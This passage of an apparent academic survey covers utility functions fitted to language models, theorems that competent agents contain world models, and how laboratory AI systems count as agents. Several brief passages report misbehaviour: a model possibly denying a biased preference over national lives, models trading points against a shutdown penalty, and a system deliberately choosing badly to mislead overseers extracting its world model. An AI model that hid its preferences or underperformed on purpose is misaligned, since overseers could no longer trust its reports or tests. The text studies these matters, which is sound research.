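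Broome's reply gives the axioms content, but it requires someone to judge which differences it is rational to care about. The axioms were attractive partly because they seemed to require no such judgements. A theorist who only wants to describe behaviour can avoid the word "rational" by fixing the list of outcomes before looking at the choices and keeping to that list afterwards.

The Allais pattern is a good test of this discipline. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the choices violate independence if the outcomes are sums of money, but not if an outcome also includes what the other option would have paid. Winning nothing is presumably worse for someone who has turned down a guaranteed million. Let u(1m) = 1 and u(5m) = 1.2, and let this regret lower utility by a further d. Risky 1 then has an expected utility of 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.01d = 1.01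 − 0.01d, so Safe 1 is better if d is greater than 1. Risky 2 is better than Safe 2, by 0.12 to 0.11, provided that those who win nothing feel no such regret, perhaps because they never learn which ticket came up.

This redescription predicts that, with d above 1, people will switch to Safe 2 if the organisers promise to announce the ticket. Anyone who chose Risky 2 and hears that ticket 1 came up will know that Safe 2 would have paid a million, so regret should lower the value of Risky 2 to 0.12 − 0.01d, which is less than the 0.11 for Safe 2. If people don't switch, the theorist needs a better reason for the redescription than that it keeps the axiom consistent with their choices.

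### Utilities for language models

A theory that ignores mechanisms should be most useful for systems whose mechanisms nobody understands well, such as large language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 of these models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

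Models do not always give the same answer, so the researchers put each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and they queried only the most informative. Each outcome x received a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the formula

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. This version of the theory tolerates occasional slips, any one of which could refute the strict axioms.

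The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if answers were chosen by coin toss. This supports transitivity, which is enough for a ranking but not for expected utility, so Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Larger models gave lotteries utilities closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

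The most widely discussed result concerned the value of human lives. The researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates between lives. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they derived a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny having this preference if asked directly.

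### Changes of wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated, but the team ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

Offering a neutral answer made much more difference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from the same countries, with and without the answer "No preference". The model chose that answer in every comparison when it was available, but a ranking of countries reappeared when it was removed. They conclude that a forced choice can produce the preference it seems to measure.

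Indifference violates no axiom, so the neutral answers are compatible with a utility function, but they are hard to reconcile with the one Mazeika and colleagues found. An agent that values all lives equally should save eleven people rather than ten, whatever their nationality, and should not consistently favour the same countries when forced to choose. Training may have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives count equally without removing the tendencies behind its forced choices. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

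The order of the options matters too. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They infer that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a fifty-fifty split, and in support of their inference, they found that this made the utilities better at predicting new choices.

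Answering "A" in both orders could also mean that the model cannot compare the two options, which would be a failure of completeness. Adding $500 to the cash option would help distinguish this from indifference. If the model were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,500 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders, we would have to call it indifferent between the car and either sum, which would violate transitivity because it presumably prefers $3,500 to $3,000.

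The order of the answers can even change a study's conclusion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports how models' agreement with statements changes after further training on different mixtures of opinions. In most cases, reversing the order reversed the direction of the change. Models without this training were also sensitive to order.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose, so a choice had at least some consequence. They randomised the order of the tasks and estimated each model's position bias separately. Several models had a large bias. After they adjusted for it, more capable models had stronger preferences, and their choices formed fewer cycles. This agrees with the earlier finding and extends it to newer models and more ordinary choices.

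*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives the strongest evidence against a single utility function. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Suppose a model chooses A over B, and B over C, more than half the time. If it has one ranking plus random noise, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All seven models violated this condition significantly, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

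Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the choices. But their condition follows only if the noise is equally large for every item, and Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 15.9. The formula then predicts that A beats B 99 per cent of the time but beats C only 69 per cent of the time, which violates the condition even though there is a single ranking. A cycle is stronger evidence against a single ordering, because in Mazeika and colleagues' formula the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. OpenAI's model GPT-OSS 20B produced such a cycle when asked whom a runaway car should hit. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

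Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings and uses one of them for each choice, so cycles arise as they did among the three partners. Such a mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. However, the number was also high, at 4.86, when OLMo 3 7B judged which of two cities has more people. Its rankings of cities can hardly be competing values, so the rankings in the moral dilemmas may not be either.

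### What a good fit shows about agency

The city populations also show that the method is limited even when the fit is good. One ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's answers about cities, as it was for its moral choices, but nobody would infer that the model wants some cities to be large. A system can order things consistently because it knows or judges something about them. When a language model is asked which state of the world it would prefer, its answer may reflect what is described as better in its training text. Consistent choices can't be enough for agency, because a printed list of 500 outcomes with a number beside each, together with the rule "pick the higher number", would satisfy completeness and transitivity.

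An agent should also act on its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did, and these predicted new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Extra effort that raises the chance of winning by δ is worth δ times the utility gained from the outcome, so a model that maximises expected utility has more reason to work for an outcome it ranks high.

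Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. They may not have believed that the sponsor would pay, but they did not simply ignore the prize, because they wrote worse when it would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman seem right to conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a motive that affects other behaviour.

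Preferences from questionnaires are also poor predictors of choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' questionnaire answers to predict their choices in the final round of several games, when there is no later round to plan for. The predictions differed from the observed outcomes, most consistently in how much money the model itself received.

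A utility function can still be informative about the kind of decision from which somebody inferred it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models how likely a patient was to have a certain illness, and separately asked them to make a diagnosis. Leaving aside the option to defer, an agent that minimises expected loss should diagnose the illness when its probability exceeds

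c₁ / (c₁ + c₂),

where c₁ is the cost of a false alarm and c₂ the cost of missing the illness. A model that does so from 20 per cent upwards is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if its decisions really rest on probabilities twice as high as those it reports, the threshold is 40 per cent and the ratio only 1.5. This is the umbrella problem again, and inferring an agent's picture of the world from its behaviour alone takes further assumptions.

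Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with the inferred costs. The models were poor at describing those costs and at adopting different ones specified in a prompt. For a hospital, the inferred costs would therefore be a better guide to a model's decisions than the model's own account, at least for similar patients.

A poor fit to a utility function can be as hard to interpret as a good one. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told models to score as many points as possible in a game where the highest-scoring move also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, and they varied its severity. In 26 of 48 combinations of model and outcome, they found no sign of a trade-off, which they take as evidence against unified preferences. But a model that always takes the points may be consistent and give the penalty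 no weight, especially since the prompt named points as the goal. Erratic switching as the penalty grows would be better evidence against a utility function.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, these did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. The activity therefore contains information about the ranking, but the model may not use it when it chooses. To find out, researchers would have to alter that activity and see whether the choices change to match.

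## A theorem that capable agents contain world models

A utility function describes what an agent prefers, but to get it the agent must choose among actions whose results are uncertain. A world model predicts those results by specifying how likely each next situation is, given the current situation and an action. Some engineers build a world model into an agent as a separate part, which the agent uses to plan. Others train an agent on which actions succeed, without giving it a model, and call it model-free. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because a robot can keep looking at the world, which is "its own best model".

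Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model. They make assumptions about the environment and how well the agent performs in it, but none about the agent's architecture or training, so the conclusion holds for any system that performs well enough.

### States, goals and regret

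Imagine a robot at the foot of a wet ramp. If it drives forward, it reaches the top with probability 0.3 and otherwise slides back. The foot and the top of the ramp are states, driving forward is an action, and 0.3 is a transition probability. An environment consists of states, actions and a transition probability for every combination of state, action and next state. Richens and colleagues make four assumptions about it:

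- There are finitely many states and actions, and at least two actions.
- The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the probabilities never change.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent always sees which state it is in.

In the theorem, an agent is a deterministic policy, meaning a rule that fully determines its next action from its goal and everything that has happened so far.

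The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. More complex goals combine these in a sequence or allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by completing a series of steps correctly, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

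The theorem requires the agent to stay within some maximum regret, δ, on every goal up to some depth, n. Regret here is the fraction by which the agent's chance of achieving a goal falls short of the best possible policy's. If δ is 0.25 and the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, the agent has to achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem doesn't require the agent to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

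### The theorem and its error bound

Let p be any transition probability in the environment. The theorem is that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate p̂ of p such that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the ramp, if the agent has no regret on goals up to depth 41, the estimate is off by at most 0.10. With δ = 0.5 at the same depth, the limit is 0.14. Deeper goals can make the error as small as one likes, as long as δ is below 1. Even if the agent achieves its goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), the estimate of the ramp's probability is within about 0.03 if the agent keeps up that rate to depth 4,001. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than the formula implies, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

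Rare events are an exception in practice. If the robot has a 0.001 chance of tipping over, the limit on the error for a perfect agent at depth 41 is 0.007, seven times the true value. Such an agent need not have learned that the robot can tip over.

The membership condition here is competence, measured by n and δ. The law is that every competent agent's policy determines a world model. As with the expected utility theorem, experiments can test only whether a system meets the condition.

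Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Model-free training may still succeed, but any agent it produces that meets the theorem's conditions will have learned a world model, even though no one gave it one. The theorem therefore removes one reason for preferring such training, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning a model.

### How bets reveal a probability

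The proof is constructive, which means that it supplies a procedure for obtaining the estimates. Suppose we want to know the robot's chance of getting up the ramp, but all we can do is give it goals and watch its first move. We offer it two alternatives:

- Turn left now, then make 20 attempts at the ramp, of which at most k succeed.
- Turn right now, then make 20 attempts at the ramp, of which more than k succeed.

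After each attempt the robot has to return to the foot of the ramp and drive forward again. It can always do so eventually, because it can reach any state from any other and has no deadline. Nothing it does can change how often an attempt succeeds. Its first turn is therefore a bet on the number of successes, and a robot with no regret will choose the likelier alternative:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first move |
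|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 76% | right |
| 5 | 42% | 58% | right |
| 6 | 61% | 39% | left |
| 7 | 77% | 23% | left |

We raise k from a low value until the robot switches from right to left. It switches at k = 6, so we estimate the probability as 6/20, or 0.3. (The published algorithm first subtracts half a success, which gives 0.275, while the proof of the general bound uses 6/20.) Each attempt has two sub-goals, driving forward at the foot of the ramp and then ending up in the correct place. Counting the first turn, 20 attempts make a goal of depth 41.

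A less competent robot reveals the probability less precisely. Betting on "at most 5" instead of "more than 5" would reduce its chance from 58 to 42 per cent, a regret of 0.29. A robot with a maximum regret of 0.28 must therefore still switch at exactly 6. If its maximum regret is 0.5, it may switch at 5, 6 or 7, and our estimate could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole model. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions, and it requires no access to the agent's internals.

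### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. On the ramp, for example, ten failures in a row (2.8 per cent) are less likely than two successes in a row (9 per cent) but slightly more likely than three (2.7 per cent). As before, the point at which the agent switches from one choice to the other narrows down the probability.

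The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents learned about it by acting at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, and the researchers trained ten agents for each length of exploration. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200 or more. For agents with only 500 steps, the same increase in depth reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.155, so deeper goals helped little when the agents had learned little about the environment.

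The error of 0.031 probably comes mostly from the agents rather than the procedure. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps allow about 100 tries at each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their maximum regret was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked because their average regret was low. This is encouraging for using it on real systems, which are also likely to fail at some goals. But the agents in the experiment were model-based, meaning they recorded how often each action led to each state and planned with those records. The procedure recovered the records from the agents' choices, without access to the records themselves. That is a good test of the procedure, but it isn't evidence that an agent trained without a model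 would come to contain one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues show in a further theorem that none is possible for agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose a robot can choose between two ramps and cares only about being at the top after its next move. It needs to know which ramp is more likely to get it there, but if it chooses the left ramp, the probabilities for left and right could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. The ramps could even be equally good, in which case either choice is optimal whatever their shared probability. Such an agent can therefore act optimally without having learned any transition probability.

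Its policy still contains some information about the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much for an agent that maximises a single reward, which depends on the state it is in. They assume that the agent's policy is optimal, deterministic and memoryless, and that an observer initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. If there are n states and m actions (n no longer stands for depth), learning the policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

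The proof relies on symmetry. A policy assigns one of m actions to each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies. Swapping the labels of the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where a different policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are so rare that they make no difference. Learning which policy is best rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the possible environments, which gives n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state. It holds whether the agent adds up rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or maximises their long-run average, and even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided that it might start in any state.

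In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit about each. An agent with one goal has a much easier task than Richens and colleagues' agents, and needs correspondingly little information about its environment. Harwood and colleagues regard a single reward as a more natural goal than betting on the number of successes, but their result requires the policy to be exactly optimal. They leave agents that are good but not optimal to later work.

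### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *Business World Model* (2026) treats this theorem as one of the origins of the modern idea of a world model, and also mentions the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham stated in 1976. Under this principle, a regulator's feedback path must include a suitable copy of the dynamics of the disturbances it corrects and the signals it follows.

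Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby proved less than their title claims. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator tries to make its system as predictable as possible. They prove, under several strong assumptions, that such a regulator must have a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. They then interpret this policy as a model of the system, with each action standing for the states in which the regulator takes it.

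On Conant and Ashby's interpretation, a regulator can count as a model of the system even if it takes the same action in every state. Suppose that one setting of a valve keeps the water in a tank at a constant level whatever flows in. A regulator that always leaves the valve at that setting is perfect, and therefore a model, but nobody could learn anything about the inflow from watching it. The newer theorem avoids this problem because it requires the agent to succeed at many goals that call for different actions, and because the recovered model predicts what will happen next.

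The theorem also differs from those that derive a utility function from consistent choices. Some of those also derive beliefs, but the beliefs only have to fit the agent's behaviour, not the facts. Richens and colleagues note that one could assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. They require the agent to succeed in the actual environment, so they can infer how well it has learned that environment.

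### Chance, hidden states and memory

Two of their assumptions are particularly restrictive: that the agent never chooses at random, and that it sees everything that matters. Many learning programs don't meet the first, and few meet the second. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops both assumptions and replaces maximum regret with average regret over a collection of goals. Its results can therefore apply to an agent that fails badly at a few goals, as the agents in the experiment did.

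The main tool is a formula for a single bet. If the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

When the better side wins 90 per cent of the time (m = 0.4), the regret is 0.89w, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 picks the worse side less than 6 per cent of the time. When the better side wins only 55 per cent of the time, the same regret allows the agent to pick the worse side 27 per cent of the time. Low regret therefore shows that the agent can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but is weak evidence that it can judge close calls. When the agent sees the state, Nayebi can recover the transition probabilities with a small average error, given enough bets of the kind in the table above.

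When part of the state is hidden, Nayebi asks the agent to bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. These bets alone are not enough to recover the probabilities, because even a perfect agent makes the same bet whether the chance is 60 or 80 per cent. The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to vary that chance. Expected utility theorists measure utilities in a similar way. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

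Nayebi also proves that some agents need memory. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that it earlier saw somebody either lock or unlock, and the door looks the same in both cases. If the door opens 90 per cent of the time in one case and 10 per cent in the other, a robot with no trace of what it saw has to bet the same way in both, so its average regret is at least 0.44. A robot that does much better must have some internal state that differs between the two cases, though the theorem does not specify what that state is.

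This conclusion applies only to distinctions that the goals depend on. If no goal depends on whether the door is locked, the robot doesn't need to remember it. Nayebi also compares variables that track lasting changes in an agent's situation to simple functional ingredients of emotion. This comparison goes well beyond the mathematics, which shows only that the agent's memory must differ when its best bets differ.

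Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows chance and hidden states, but still assumes a maximum regret. This maximum must be below ½ because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would win half the time, which would keep its regret from exceeding ½ even though its choices revealed nothing.

Cifuentes concludes that a competent agent's policy determines the transition probabilities even if all states look the same to the agent. The apparent conflict with Nayebi's result arises because the two results use different kinds of goals. Nayebi's goals concern what the agent will observe, while Cifuentes's concern the true states, so an agent may achieve one of Cifuentes's goals without being able to tell that it has. After making its bet, an agent that cannot tell states apart can wander at random until it has made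 all 20 attempts at the ramp. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

Transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the robot has an even chance of slipping on either of two ramps, tries the left one and slips. If the cause was a worn tyre, perhaps it would have slipped on the right one too, but if each ramp has its own wet patches, perhaps not. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so Nayebi concludes that even a perfect score on the bets would not settle whether the robot would have slipped on the right ramp. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt shows that agents able to adapt to many changes in their environment need a causal model, which contains more information than the transition probabilities.

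### A table of bets

Richens and colleagues say that learning a competent policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. It also doesn't show that the agent stores the model as a separate part.

We could recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent that doesn't contain them. The environment in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 20 attempts and a bet for each k from 1 to 20, the procedure uses 40,000 goals. An engineer who knew the environment could store the better first move for each goal in a machine, then have the machine wander at random, as in Cifuentes's proof, until it had made the required attempts. This machine would do as well at the 40,000 goals as any agent could. We could recover all 2,000 probabilities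 approximately from its first moves, but it contains only a list of those moves and never predicts anything.

The list contains the information, since the engineer had to know the probabilities to write it. But the machine couldn't use that information to pursue a new goal, because the list has no entry for one. Saying that the machine "contains a world model" may lead people to expect abilities like this that it doesn't have.

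Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical machine could list a move for every goal up to depth 41. An agent that could pursue all of them would need a compact way to work out its moves, and a stored set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. A very general agent is therefore likely to contain a usable model. However, this argument depends on limits to memory, which the theorem does not assume, and other compact methods may exist.

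Engineers have also designed systems that learn a world model and a policy jointly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers these designs and discusses language models as implicit world models. In such systems, the world model may not be a separable component.

### Looking inside a network that plans

To find out whether a system uses a model, researchers have to study its mechanism, as the mechanist critics of functional explanation would expect. Richens and colleagues cite one such study, *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, by Thomas Bush and four colleagues (2025). It examines a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network's designers had given it no world model or planning procedure.

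Bush and colleagues trained simple formulas, called probes, to predict which way the network would later push a box off each square, using only its internal activity. The probes succeeded, which suggested that the activity contained a plan. As with the utilities of language models, that alone would not show that the network used the plan, so the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, and this influenced what the network did. The way its plans developed also resembled a search running forwards and backwards at the same time.

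This shows that the plan exists before the network acts on it, that researchers can locate it, and that changing it changes the behaviour. The theorem could not show any of this, and it doesn't even apply to Sokoban. It requires every state to be reachable from every other, but a Sokoban player can't pull boxes, only push them, so a box in a corner stays there.

Probes also have drawbacks. Researchers have to decide in advance which features to look for, and may have to train new probes when the network or its surroundings change. Richens and colleagues add that even when a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or partly in the probe. Altering the network's activity reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. But a probe can find knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour. If an agent represented the ramp's probability accurately but planned so badly that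 its bets were worthless, the behavioural procedure would fail but a probe might still work.

### How far real systems meet the assumptions

Few real environments meet the theorem's conditions exactly. A household robot that breaks a vase can't return to the state in which the vase was whole. Transition probabilities also change over time, for example as roads get busier or customers change their minds. A large number of states is a practical obstacle too, because an investigator has to pose a set of bets for every combination of state, action and next state. This took 2,000 sets in an environment with 20 states, and would take about 5 million in one with 1,000 states and 5 actions.

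The assumption about goals may be harder to satisfy than those about the environment. Many systems can follow long instructions, but people don't normally give instructions like "turn left and then succeed at most six times out of 20". To choose well, an agent has to know how often it gets up the ramp and also compare binomial probabilities. A robot that knew it gets up the ramp three times in ten might still miscalculate, and we would then recover the wrong probability from its choices. Success at ordinary tasks, even long ones, therefore doesn't show that a system meets the theorem's conditions.

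Richens and colleagues hope people could use such procedures to extract a world model from a capable system and check the safety of its plans, especially where the system understands its surroundings better than its overseers do. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the system becomes more competent, but this guarantee depends on the system doing nearly as well as it could on the test goals. If it chose badly on purpose, the extracted model could be wrong, and the overseers would need some other way to detect this.

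A weaker conclusion may be more realistic for systems that act on instructions in ordinary language. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents which achieve a range of intentions stated in language must have partial world models, which make good predictions only for the states and actions that matter to what a user wants. For example, a robot clearing a table needs to predict what happens when it grips a cup by the handle, but not what happens when it pushes each crumb a millimetre to the left. In tests on tabletop robot tasks, partial models left fewer options to search through and earned higher rewards than full ones.

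## Laboratory AI systems described in three ways

In the world-model theorem, any system with a policy counts as an agent. Philosophers usually require more, and van Lier asks what scientists should require before they call the AI systems in their laboratories agents. She applies all three modelling strategies to the same few systems so that the results can be compared.

### Systems that correct qubits and run experiments

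Van Lier uses an account of experiments from the philosopher Claus Beisbart, in which an experimenter intervenes on a thing and observes it to learn how it behaves. She says that a technology plays an active role in research if it can intervene and observe by itself. A microscope is passive because someone has to point it at something. She also counts a fully automated experiment as passive, because a scientist still chooses the settings and procedure and draws the conclusions.

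A self-driving laboratory automates some of those decisions. A robotic platform prepares and measures samples, and a learning program chooses the next experiment. The program often uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next settings to try because they look promising or because the model's predictions for them are uncertain. Such a laboratory can run for days or weeks without human intervention. When van Lier wrote, most of these laboratories did routine work, though faster than people and with fewer mistakes.

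Van Lier's other example is quantum error correction, where Convy and colleagues' network would both observe and intervene. She also describes a system based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. Its designers want it to change the structure of the error-correcting code, even while a computation is running. Like the network, it had worked only in simulation when she wrote.

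In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, 2025), a learning program controls more than a thousand settings on Willow, a superconducting quantum processor. The settings include the strength and frequency of the pulses that operate the qubits, and go out of date as the hardware drifts. Engineers normally stop the computation to recalibrate. The program instead makes small changes to all the settings at once, counts how often the detectors signal an error, and moves the settings towards the values that produced the fewest error signals. After experts had tuned the processor as well as they could, the program reduced the errors left after correction by about another 20 per cent. The researchers ran a short computation many times, preparing the qubits afresh each time, and have tested the method on a single long computation only in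 simulation.

### Four levels of scientist

For the Gricean strategy, van Lier could start with a machine that only moves objects about and add capacities until it can perform an experiment. She prefers to build up a scientist instead, and then see how far existing systems get. Her scientist has four levels:

1. The juvenile scientist has no background knowledge and stumbles around, learning the regularities of its environment.
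2. The hypothesizing scientist still works alone but has built up a considerable body of hypotheses.
3. The collaborating scientist communicates with others and compares their work with its own.
4. The contributing scientist makes contributions that the scientific community accepts as valid.

She places most systems of the time between the first two levels. For example, a learning program that Ried and colleagues described in 2019 discovers abstract variables by moving through its environment, as a juvenile scientist would, but it also learns to predict the results of its experiments, which belongs to the second level. Her candidate for the third level is a set of neural networks by Nautrup and colleagues, which pass each other the information each needs to answer its question. She calls this a very simplistic example.

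A robot scientist named Adam is harder to classify. Its designers wanted it to carry out the whole research cycle: forming hypotheses, testing them, and starting again. But it needed a lot of help from technicians, and its programmers had supplied many of the facts it used. The designers asked whether these facts counted as knowledge or merely information. Van Lier thinks such cases are useful because they show which parts of the model need to be more specific.

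The levels differ from Grice's pirots, which keep their earlier capacities when their builder adds new ones. Van Lier explains that scientists at the second and fourth levels contribute something of their own, while those at the first and third do not, so a system could lose an ability by moving up from the second level to the third. Reaching the fourth level also depends on other people. Two identical robots could submit the same result to different journals, and only the one with the more lenient referee would be a contributing scientist. An engineer can't build acceptance into a machine, but could try to build in an ability that tends to earn it, such as answering criticism.

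Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, puts that ability at the top of his own four levels. He wants to know who is responsible when a self-driving car or a military robot kills someone. All his levels apply within a limited domain:

1. A basic agent pursues goals on the basis of representations. His example, which he takes from Pettit, is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
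2. A principled agent also follows rules about how it may pursue its goals, as a footballer does.
3. A supervised agent does this under an authority who can stop it or take over.
4. A responsible agent understands criticism of what it does, and can either defend its conduct or change it.

A self-driving laboratory that keeps below a set temperature and has a technician supervising it would probably reach Nyholm's third level. On van Lier's scale, it would be around the second, since it shares nothing with other scientists. The two placements are compatible because Nyholm's highest level is an agent that can take responsibility, while van Lier's is one that can do science. Neither scale therefore measures how much agency a machine has overall.

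Nyholm also argues that machines of this kind rarely act on their own. He thinks a self-driving car is better described as collaborating with the people who start, supervise and manage its driving, with those people in charge. A similar description could apply to a laboratory in which people choose the property to improve, supply the materials and decide when to stop.

### Scientist, instrument or corporation

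The first of Van Lier's three analogies for AI systems in research is with a human scientist. She wants to know when we would regard an AI system as a member of the research team, and the analogy makes us consider what we expect of a scientist, such as reasoning, creative thinking and perhaps imagination. Suppose a self-driving laboratory tests 500 alloys and finds an unusually strong one. A doctoral student would get credit for that, but might also have noticed a strange smell from the furnace or decided halfway through that the project was a waste of time. Anyone who thinks of the laboratory as a scientist may wrongly assume it would do these things too.

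The second analogy is with an instrument. Biologists can see micro-organisms only through a microscope, but they attribute agency only to the person using it. Van Lier accepts that AI systems are still instruments in the sense that they serve somebody else's research, and hopes the comparison will show why people nevertheless expect them to be active. One reason is that these systems, unlike a microscope, choose what to examine next. Thinking of the laboratory as an instrument sensibly encourages scientists to calibrate it and check its readings. But it also encourages them to look for a broken part when something goes wrong, such as the program spending a week on unpromising alloys, even though every part may be working as its designers intended.

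The third analogy compares the laboratory to a corporation. A self-driving laboratory is a set of technologies that together do a scientist's job, just as a removals firm is a set of people who together do a job. If the firm is an agent over and above its members, we can ask whether the laboratory is one over and above its robot arm and its program, and if not, why not. This analogy focuses on the whole system, which the other two tend to neglect. But List and Pettit's impossibility theorem is about combining the conflicting judgements of a group's members, and a robot arm has no judgement about which alloy to test. The main puzzle about group agents therefore doesn't arise for a laboratory in which a single program makes all the choices.

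### AI systems as human testifiers

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) develops another analogy, between AI systems and human testifiers (people who pass on knowledge by telling others), and gives rules for using it. On most definitions, testifying requires an intention to communicate, and Bell presumes that current AI systems have no intentions. Freiman (2024) deals with this by introducing a new concept, "AI-testimony", which covers outputs that have propositional content, reach the user without another person's direct involvement, and seem to the user like something a person would say. Bell doubts that new concepts help to answer practical questions, such as when to rely on a system. He prefers to keep the ordinary concept of testimony and treat an AI system as if it were a human testifier, while remembering that this is only a model.

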